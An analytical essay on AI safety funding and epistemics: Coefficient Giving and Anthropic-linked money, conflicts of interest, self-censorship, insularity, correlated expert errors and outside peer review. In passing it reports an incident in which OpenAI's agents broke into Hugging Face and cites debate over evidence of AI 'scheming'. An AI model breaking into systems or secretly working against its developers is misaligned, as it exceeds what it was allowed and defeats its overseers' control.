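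The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, lists eleven funders with their past and expected giving for 2025 and 2026. The table below totals its entries.

| Year | Basis | Total | Coefficient Giving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | McAleese | $111 million | $64 million | 57% |
| 2024 | McAleese, with Coefficient's own figure | $216 million | $168 million | 78% |
| 2025 | *AI safety funder bulletin* | about $550 million | $400 million | 72% |
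| 2026, expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* | about $1.8 billion | $1 billion | 56% |

These numbers are rough. The bulletin leaves out Coefficient's non-public grants and may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. The bulletin's figure of $400 million for 2025 is also higher than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for a narrower set of programmes. Several of the 2026 entries are extrapolations. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, is double the figure for the first half of the year. All of these counts record commitments, so a grant that a lab will spend over several years can raise one year's total and leave the next year's lower.

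The growth is much larger than these errors. McAleese cites an estimate of $9 million for the whole field in 2017, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient's share is expected to fall from 72% to 56%, which would make the field less dependent on one donor. Some of that fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation gave nothing in this area in 2025, and the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $250 million. Without the foundation's money, Coefficient's share would be about 65%.

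### Money from Anthropic

A much bigger change may come from Anthropic. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Forbes estimated that each held about 1.8% of the company. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, the seven pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total, roughly 21 times the bulletin's forecast for all its funders' AI safety spending in 2026. Employees also have money to give. That month, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares.

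Nobody knows how much AI wealth will go to AI risk research, or when. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has predicted that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that this figure is a modelled projection, that it isn't limited to AI safety, and that it assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

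These donors would have different interests from the earlier ones. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested in Anthropic, but Forbes India's *Change agents* valued that stake at about $500 million in November 2025, when his personal fortune and their foundation together held about $21 billion. An Anthropic founder's wealth is mostly shares in a company whose models the grantees may test.

A founder who pledges shares to charity still has an interest in their price. Suppose she owns 1.8% of a $380 billion company, or about $6.8 billion in shares, and has pledged about $5.5 billion of that. If a damning safety report lowers the share price by 10%, she loses about $140 million and the charities she wants to help lose about $550 million. She could be unselfish and still hope that the report is wrong. The same is true of donors who have arranged for charity to receive the proceeds of their investments.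 Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces one such arrangement, under which the supply of bed nets will depend slightly on how well those investments do.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the rewriting of the company's safety policy, which recommends that independent bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review its safety claims. Transformer quotes him as saying that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore appear to satisfy the policy while hoping for a large donation from employees with large shareholdings.

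Stan goes further and argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with their share prices. That is overstated while Coefficient supplies more than half of the money, unless its backers own more AI shares than the known stake suggests. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on his questions thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

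### "Democratising Risk" and the fear of losing grants

Donors can also affect research without acting, if researchers expect them to punish criticism. The best-known complaint of this kind dates from December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted the paper "Democratising Risk".

In their paper on the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, Cremer and Kemp argued that the field was dominated by one framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines a hope that technology will transform humanity with the moral views that more happy lives make a better world and that the far future matters enormously. They objected that few people hold this combination of values, that the approach uses vague definitions and neglects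 what other fields know about assessing risk, and that it could be used to justify dangerous measures. They wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic control over decisions that affect everyone.

Cremer published an account of the paper's reception alongside it. The paper was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers were helpful, but others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures in EA could cost people their funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was warranted, but that a field that works under such fear is neither free nor fair.

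Aaron Gertler, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, replied that he thought the fear unwarranted. Cremer's institute had dozens of researchers and received regular grants from Open Philanthropy, and he found it inconceivable that the foundation would cut off its funding over one paper. Kemp's centre did not appear in the foundation's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. He argued that Open Philanthropy had funded so many scholars that some must already have written things it disagreed with. He had also looked for a documented case of punishment and found only vague accusations without names.

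Cremer largely agreed with him about Open Philanthropy. She hadn't seen good evidence for the scholars' fear either, and her own dealings with the foundation suggested the opposite. But she said that people with power over junior researchers' jobs and grants had believed it and acted on it, which can happen even when a foundation behaves well.

Gertler's argument is good evidence about what Open Philanthropy would do to a critic, but much weaker evidence about self-censorship. If researchers are afraid of losing funding, hardly anyone publishes criticism, and the funder has nobody to punish. A reader should therefore expect to find no punished critics whether the funder is tolerant or nobody has dared to test it. William MacAskill's public offer in the same discussion to help fund criticism of EA was useful because it showed frightened researchers that he was willing to support such work,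 which they could not have inferred from the lack of punishment.

Cremer's testimony has limits too. If it is accurate, some people feared for their funding and some of them pressed the authors not to publish, but it can't establish how common that was. She understandably withheld the names to protect people's privacy, so nobody else can check what they said or meant. The paper was still published, and a reader who wanted to know how often such pressure succeeds would need to count the papers that weren't.

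An anonymous survey could estimate how common self-censorship is by using a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I have softened or shelved a conclusion because a funder might dislike it." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the fifth statement is true of about 30% of respondents. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the survey would need most of the field to take part. It also wouldn't show whether the fear of displeasing funders was justified.

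### The Stanford Review's network of ties

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published an investigation of what it called a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for slowing AI down. Part of the article concerns a 91-page report by METR and Redwood Research on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The article tries to show that the investigators belonged to the EA network, and it counts very different things as evidence.

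Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood have both had EA Forum accounts since 2014. Shlegeris also once dated Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Sam Bankman-Fried. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's three authors, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, has a forum account and used to work with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's largest donors.

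By the grades above, that last tie matters most. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, a sum the article doesn't mention. Greenblatt's employer therefore depends heavily on a donor with strong opinions about AI risk, and readers of his report should know that. Cotra's old job at the donor is weaker evidence, though it should be disclosed. The forum accounts are almost no evidence of bias, because anyone who wants to argue with effective altruists on their main website needs one, and both Bouchard and Cremer published their criticisms there. If careful and biased researchers are equally likely to have an account, having one is not evidence about the quality of a researcher's work. Shlegeris's former girlfriend has no apparent bearing on what OpenAI's agents did.

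Some of the claims in The Stanford Review's article are better supported than others. Campos and Schiff also report that Christiano's organisation incubated an auditing group. But the article says that Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute, while Campos and Schiff name Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, as a co-founder. The article also links Page Hedley, who helped organise an open letter about slowing AI down, to Bankman-Fried's money, on the grounds that he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley held that job from 2024 to 2025, but the fund had collapsed in November 2022 and could no longer make grants.

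The article leaves out a tie that could bias the report in the opposite direction, in OpenAI's favor. Stan reports that OpenAI brought in the investigators, and an outside group that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. The article also doesn't identify any errors in the report's 91 pages. It shows that the people involved know one another and that Redwood has a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict changed the report.

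Totals can also mislead by association. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a "$43 billion pipeline" of money from EA donors and people connected with Anthropic. Most of that is $37.8 billion in pledges, which the group adds to the $5.9 billion that donors have already spent. Money that has only been pledged can't have paid for a finding, although the hope of getting some of it could still influence one.

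### Which way the interests push

Critics disagree about which way EA money biases research. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in funding for studying and reducing existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. In his view, the money makes AI look too dangerous. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses the same donors of the opposite bias. Transformer reports her claim that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

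Weiss-Blatt's total is plausible. Coefficient's grants by 2023, plus its own figures for 2024 and 2025, come to about $850 million, excluding other donors. But the total doesn't show which way the money sways research, and Sacks has a financial interest too. As an investor in AI companies, he does better when the public is less afraid of AI. So does Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates it sees as hostile to AI, and pledged another $25 million for 2026.

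Suppose a research group reports that Anthropic's newest model is too dangerous to release. A donor who has long believed that AI is dangerous will find this easy to accept. A donor with Anthropic shares will lose money, and one with investments across the whole industry probably will too. A donor with OpenAI shares might gain from a rival's trouble, or lose if the report leads to stricter rules for every company. Moskovitz and Tallinn both believe AI is dangerous and have investments that connect them to Anthropic, so they have reasons both to accept the finding and to resist it, and nobody can work out the net effect from a list of their ties.

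If the group calls the model dangerous, critics can blame the donor's convictions, and if it calls the model safe, they can blame the shares. Since the accusation of bias fits either result, it can't be tested. A reader can guard against this by writing down which result each serious tie would favor before she looks at the finding. A finding that goes against all the ties deserves some extra trust. If it agrees with the strongest tie, its methods need a closer check, but she has to find something wrong before calling it biased.

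### What a funding-effect study would compare

People arguing about EA money have mostly cited individual cases rather than pooled comparisons like the Cochrane review. The Stanford Review cites no comparison of findings by funder, and neither do Cremer and Gertler in their exchange. McAleese and the funder bulletin count dollars but don't look at what the funded research concluded.

To measure a funding effect, a researcher would first need a question that many studies have answered, such as whether a certain kind of AI model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Public grant databases could identify the EA-funded studies, starting with the 226 grants that the *AI safety funder bulletin* attributes to Coefficient Giving for 2025. A search of journals and preprints could find the rest. The researcher would set the rules for including a study before reading any conclusions,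 and would record the grade of each study's tie to EA funding rather than just a yes or no. Raters who couldn't see who wrote or funded each study would then judge whether it found a high risk and whether its conclusion went beyond its results.

Suppose 60 of 100 EA-funded studies find a high risk, compared with 40 of 80 other studies. The risk ratio is 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.91 to 1.57. That range includes both no effect and an effect larger than the Cochrane review found for drug companies. The researcher would need nearly 400 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%, and few questions about AI risk have been studied that many times.

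A neutral comparison group is also hard to find. When one donor supplies more than half of the money, few studies have no EA funding, and AI companies with their own interests pay for some of those. Even government grants can contain EA money, as the NSF programme shows. The researcher would do better to compare several kinds of funder than to treat all non-EA funding as neutral.

Even a clear difference would leave open how it arose. Donors may change what researchers conclude, or they may pick researchers who already believe it. To separate the two, the researcher could follow the same people over time. Imagine forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average before their first EA grant and at 30% two years later. Similar forecasters without grants went from 20% to 28% over the same period, presumably because of news about AI. The grants would then account for 2 percentage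 points of the rise:

$$(30 - 20) - (28 - 20) = 2$$

The method assumes that the two groups' forecasts would have moved together if nobody had received a grant. That is doubtful if donors pick people who are already becoming more worried, so several earlier forecasts from each person would help. Selection needs a separate test of whether grant recipients already gave higher estimates than rejected applicants. Only the funders have the full list of rejected applicants, so they would have to share it.

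The expected Anthropic donations make a before-and-after study more practical, because many researchers have not yet received any of that money. Someone could collect these researchers' published estimates and ratings of AI companies now, and compare them with what the same people publish after the grants arrive.

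## Measuring shared demographics and shared assumptions

AïdaLahlou also objects that the people who study AI risk are too similar. Tracing their funding can't settle this, but surveys can show roughly how similar they are. It is harder to find out whether the similarity makes them wrong about AI, since people can be alike in many ways unrelated to their forecasts.

### Who takes part

The think tank Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey of effective altruists every year or two. Moss and Sleegers's demographic report on the 2024 survey covers 2,078 people. Of those who answered each question, 68.8% were men, 75% were White, and the median age was 31. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Nearly half of the respondents were vegetarian or vegan, which is probably better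 evidence of a shared moral outlook than their age or gender.

Nobody knows how well the survey respondents represent the movement, because there is no membership list to compare them with. Moss and Sleegers suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. The number who answered the question about gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024.

A bigger problem is that most effective altruists don't study AI. Only 18.5% of respondents named research as their main way of having an impact through their career, including research on malaria and farm animals. Men were more likely than women to choose research, so the movement's researchers are probably more male than the movement as a whole. Some AI risk researchers have never considered themselves effective altruists and would have no reason to take the survey.

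Survey figures for the forum LessWrong come closer to measuring shared assumptions. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of how people discuss AI risk there, 56.5% of users work in computing, 67.1% are atheists and 63.9% accept consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. Users chose whether to answer the survey, and many of them don't do research.

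The fair comparison group for AI risk researchers funded by effective altruism donors is AI researchers in general. Both groups are mostly men, so recruiting reviewers from ordinary computer science departments might not change the gender balance much. The groups may differ more in politics, diet and moral philosophy, but testing that would require surveying both with the same personal questions.

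### How twenty experts can count as two

Suppose twenty forecasters each estimate when AI will be able to do most office jobs, and each is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too early and others too late, and their average will typically be off by only about two years. But if they all relied on the same misleading graph, they will mostly be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't help much.

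Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* experts has an error with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* experts with unrelated errors would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

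$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 20 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Typical error of the 20 experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 2.2 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 3.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 7.2 years |

However many insiders join, the effective number of experts can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5. Suppose an outsider joins the twenty who is as accurate as each of them but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If the outsider's estimate gets about a third of the weight, the effective number rises from 1.9 to 2.9, while adding a thousand more insiders instead would raise it by less than 0.1.

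This depends on giving the outsider enough weight and on her knowing the subject. In a plain average of all 21 people, she would add only about 0.2 of an opinion. If her typical error is twice as large as the others', she adds 0.25 of an opinion even with the best possible weighting, so a reviewer who is independent because she has never thought about AI would add little.

In the formula, *r* measures the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. If twenty doctors look at an X-ray and correctly agree that a leg is broken, they have identical opinions but no errors to correlate. Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, for the same reason nobody can measure their false-alarm rate. The values 0.5 and 0.1 are illustrations, and a reader can't infer either from the fact that most effective altruists are men.

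### How a community comes to share its assumptions

If *r* can't be estimated from demographics, it helps to look at how the same mistake could reach many researchers. "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, describes how people concerned about AI risk build a community and produce knowledge. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what it knows. The paper argues that effective altruists, existential risk researchers and others with overlapping interests had merged into one such community.

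They opened with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. One community has shaped both her reading and her career choice, and it increasingly shapes what governments and journalists think about AI.

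The study looked at four mechanisms, the first of which was online community-building, including forums and career advice. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand. This gatekeeping keeps out a lot of rubbish, but it may also make it harder for a newcomer who rejects the usual assumptions to get a hearing.

The second mechanism was forecasting, which can spread an assumption because people who quote a forecast's date rarely repeat the reasoning behind it. The third was research papers, which can turn a moral concern about humanity's future into technical problems that a student can work on without debating the concern itself. The fourth was prize competitions, in which the organisers choose the problem and decide what counts as a good answer. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that the community's ways of recruiting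 people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that its ideas will stay influential because its members hold jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

The study is descriptive, so it can't show how strong any of these effects are. The researchers chose not to examine rival communities in depth, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether this one is unusually closed. Physics departments, for example, also give their students books, career advice and prizes. And explaining how a belief spreads doesn't show whether it is false.

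The researchers were outsiders, but they brought assumptions too. Their article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the internet studies journal First Monday. The issue's editors argued in their introduction, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed's view, as summarised in the notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, is that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". By Bero and Grundy's rules, her opinion is an interest, not a conflict.

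Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some of them live with, date and work alongside one another. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for his research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. Some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its funding would not lead one to expect this criticism.

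The article also gives an example of how insularity can harm research. Many newcomers to AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Language-processing researchers complain that these newcomers reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. If the complaint is right, the field has wasted effort, but that doesn't mean its conclusions are false.

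In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who deal more with present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. Of the collaborations between authors with at least two papers, 83.1% stayed within safety or within ethics. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

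The method makes the two camps look more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because they share at least one paper. About half of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI risk research appears, and many of the papers it counted as "safety" were by people who may have no connection with effective altruism.

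### What critics with other assumptions can see

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption seldom notice it. This gives a field a reason to want critics who think differently, even if everyone in it is honest and competent. One of her examples was the study of human origins. Anthropologists who thought that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones as hunting tools. Others pointed out that women could have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants, an explanation that also fitted the evidence but hadn't occurred to the first group.

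Longino thought that a community becomes more objective when critics have somewhere to publish, the community responds to them, everyone answers to some shared standards, and qualified people can argue as equals. She didn't think that outsiders are right more often. An institute that invites an outsider's review but does nothing with it has met at most one of these four conditions.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Victor Wang (2024) makes one such challenge to AI risk research by asking "safety for whom?" Wang recalls a speech at a 2023 AI summit in which Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures. Wang argues that talk of a risk to all humanity assumes everyone is in the same position, when ordinary AI systems already hurt some groups much more than others.

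Wang's argument exposes an assumption about which harms deserve attention, and donors should consider that assumption when deciding what to fund. But the argument doesn't affect the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster who puts that probability at 10% could accept everything Wang says without changing the estimate.

Transformer quotes a paper that challenges the evidence on "scheming", in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. Its authors compare research on scheming to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language. They warn that a small, overlapping group of researchers, most of whom already expect very powerful AI soon, may see rogue behaviour where there is a more ordinary explanation. The critics take the risk seriously and want more rigorous tests, which researchers could run whatever their views on effective altruism.

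AI safety researchers may be better at criticising their own work than at getting others to criticise it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Nine substantively discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The zero is also somewhat unfair to new papers, which can't cite replications that nobody has had time to do. Still, Longino would have expected the limitations sections to miss any assumptions that all the authors shared.

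### Do similar people hold similar opinions?

Defenders of the field can reply that people with similar demographics may still disagree on the questions that matter. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, partly supports this. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. The interviewer had expected less disagreement with the standard views.

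The interviewer had also picked people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the field as a whole may disagree less than the interviewees did. All 17 were at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. They disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen rather than whether it was worth worrying about. When asked about the community's mistakes, several named insularity or too little independent thought. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and some of these opinions have probably changed since.

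To see how far safety researchers differ from others who know about AI, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the same questions to both. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a big machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average ratings for five of the statements were:

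| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

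The gap is very wide on whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI and fairly narrow on whether an AI would want to preserve itself. If that pattern held in a larger sample, a review panel should spend its time on the first question.

Only ten respondents were safety researchers, and it seems that only seven of them answered this part, because all nine of their average ratings match sevenths rounded to two decimal places (1.29 is 9/7, for example). Most of the ten had come through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded Field's survey, so the sample was far from independent. Field collected no personal information, so we can't tell from the survey whether the two groups also differ in age, gender or nationality.

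Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a tool that people control, and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. This is the kind of background assumption Longino had in mind, since the same experiment can look reassuring or frightening depending on which view the reader starts from. But Field's correlations can't go into the formula for independent opinions, because they are between different beliefs, and the formula's *r* is the correlation between different people's errors.

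### Whether the arguments came first

Another reply is that members may have joined the community because they heard the arguments for worrying about AI and found them convincing, rather than starting to worry because they joined. If so, their agreement is no more suspicious than geologists' agreement that the Earth is old. Linch's claim that altruists with no rationalist friends would have reached the same view by 2025 is a version of this reply.

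In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about ideas from AI safety research were less likely to dismiss the risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Many respondents knew little about such ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the claim that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

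However, the correlations are weak. The strongest between familiarity and any belief that Field highlights is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about the subject and learn its vocabulary than people who think it is silly.

Field ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and people don't change career after five minutes of reading. The result doesn't support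 the reply, but it is a poor test of whether months of study would persuade people.

If the arguments did come first, the community may not have indoctrinated its members, but their agreement is still very weak evidence that they are right. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists hear the case for AI risk, 800 are convinced, and 40 of those go to work in the field. Now suppose only 50 are convinced, and 40 of those go to work in the field. In both scenarios, the field has 40 members who all find the case convincing. To tell the scenarios apart, we would need to know how many people understood the case and rejected it, and those people work somewhere else.

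*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post first drafted in December 2022, raises the concern that some participants believe AI risk is important without fully understanding why, or without having encountered strong counterarguments. This is one insider's impression, and the post doesn't count how many participants fit the description.

Surveys of AI researchers in general come closer to the missing figure, though most respondents have never studied the arguments closely. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the worry isn't confined to effective altruists. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about half of the respondents to a much bigger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, gave at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction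 or something similarly bad.

Such figures depend heavily on who responds. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he thought the questions took the existential threat for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried the profession is. Field's response rate was only about 10%, and Field acknowledges the same risk.

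The wording of the question also affects the results. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Judging by the headline of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most answers were something other than extinction. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment if she thinks they are nearly certain.

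### Why the origin of a belief can matter

The most general reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, and benzene is in fact a ring. Rejecting an argument about AI because its author lives in a group house in Berkeley is a plain mistake in reasoning.

Shared assumptions matter much more when the researchers' own judgment is the evidence than when the evidence is a proof or a test that anyone can rerun. A minister who hears that most experts in the field put the chance of catastrophe above 10% is relying on how many of them there are as well as on their competence. If they all took the same assumption from the same forum, she has fewer independent opinions to rely on than she thinks.

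What a reviewer has read and where she trained matter more in spotting shared assumptions than her age or gender. A 31-year-old man from Oxford who designs control systems for aircraft could be a better check on an AI risk paper than a 60-year-old woman who has spent a decade on LessWrong. Many researchers have backgrounds like his. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on making AI safe, found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others covered deliberate attacks on models and the safe control of machines in uncertain surroundings.

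Engineers who do this work know a lot about how AI systems fail and needn't have any tie to effective altruism. But many of them may never have encountered the arguments they would be reviewing, just as most of the academics in Field's study hadn't encountered instrumental convergence. Someone would have to give the engineers time to read the arguments first.

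## Deciding whether peer review by outsiders would help

In June 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad argued on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that effective altruists should use peer review far more often. His reasons were that peer review makes research better and that people outside the movement won't take unreviewed work seriously. These reasons need separate evidence, because reviewers could improve a paper without persuading any of its critics, and people who should have stayed sceptical could trust a bad paper because a journal published it.

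### What Thorstad thinks is missing

Thorstad describes how academic papers are ordinarily reviewed. The author sends the paper to a journal that is independent of her and run by leading scholars. Before publishing anything, the editors send the paper to specialists, who usually hold a PhD in the field and have published on similar subjects. At least two of them write anonymous reports, so they can be blunt about a powerful author without suffering for it. In many fields, they don't know who the author is either. They can recommend acceptance, rejection or changes, and the paper may go through several rounds of review before the editors decide.

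Thorstad thinks that many of the most central EA writings have gone through nothing like peer review. They appear on blogs, podcasts and forums devoted to the movement or to AI alignment, which tend to favour the movement's usual opinions. Few commenters have spent years on the subject, and nobody can make the author change anything. Open Philanthropy did commission some reviews before publication, but it told authors who their reviewers were, and Thorstad had never heard of it scrapping a report because of negative reviews.

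EA researchers might reply that they already show drafts to colleagues. Thorstad answers that academics do this too, and then submit the paper for peer review.

Thorstad's description fits forum essays much better than technical work on AI, and he doesn't count how much there is of each. In one of his examples, anonymous critics wrote that the public research of Conjecture, an AI safety company, fell below the standard of a workshop paper, and urged the company to set up internal peer review. Conjecture called this a hit piece and declined to answer in detail. Thorstad takes the reply as a bad sign, which seems fair, but the example also shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in research without journal review.

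Thorstad's description doesn't require reviewers to lack ties to effective altruism, which is a bigger gap in the argument for anyone who wants outsiders to do the reviewing. An editor who receives a paper on scheming AI models will look for people who have published on scheming, and many of them may have grants from the same donor as the author. Readers can't check this because the reviewers are anonymous. An author who wants to answer a charge of insularity would have to ask the editor for at least one reviewer with no EA funding, and say in the paper that she had asked.

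### What citations and surveys can show

Thorstad cites two studies that compare reviewers' verdicts with how the work later fared. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) found that among research projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better reviewer scores produced more publications and citations. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals later received more citations when referees had recommended them more strongly.

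These are good studies, and they show that reviewers' opinions aren't random. But scholars cite papers because they are useful, fashionable, famous or wrong in an interesting way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was cited extremely often as a preprint. If most people in a field share a mistaken assumption, they may cite the papers that share it and ignore the rest, and reviewers' scores will predict citations very well.

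His other evidence is a survey of researchers by Mark Ware. Of those who answered, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, 85% thought it greatly helps scientific communication, and 89% said it had improved their own last published paper. The last question excludes papers that reviewers rejected for good. The respondents had also made their careers in this system, which may have biased them in its favor. Still, authors know best what changed between their first draft and the printed version, so it would be wrong to dismiss the 89% figure entirely.

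### How many mistakes reviewers catch

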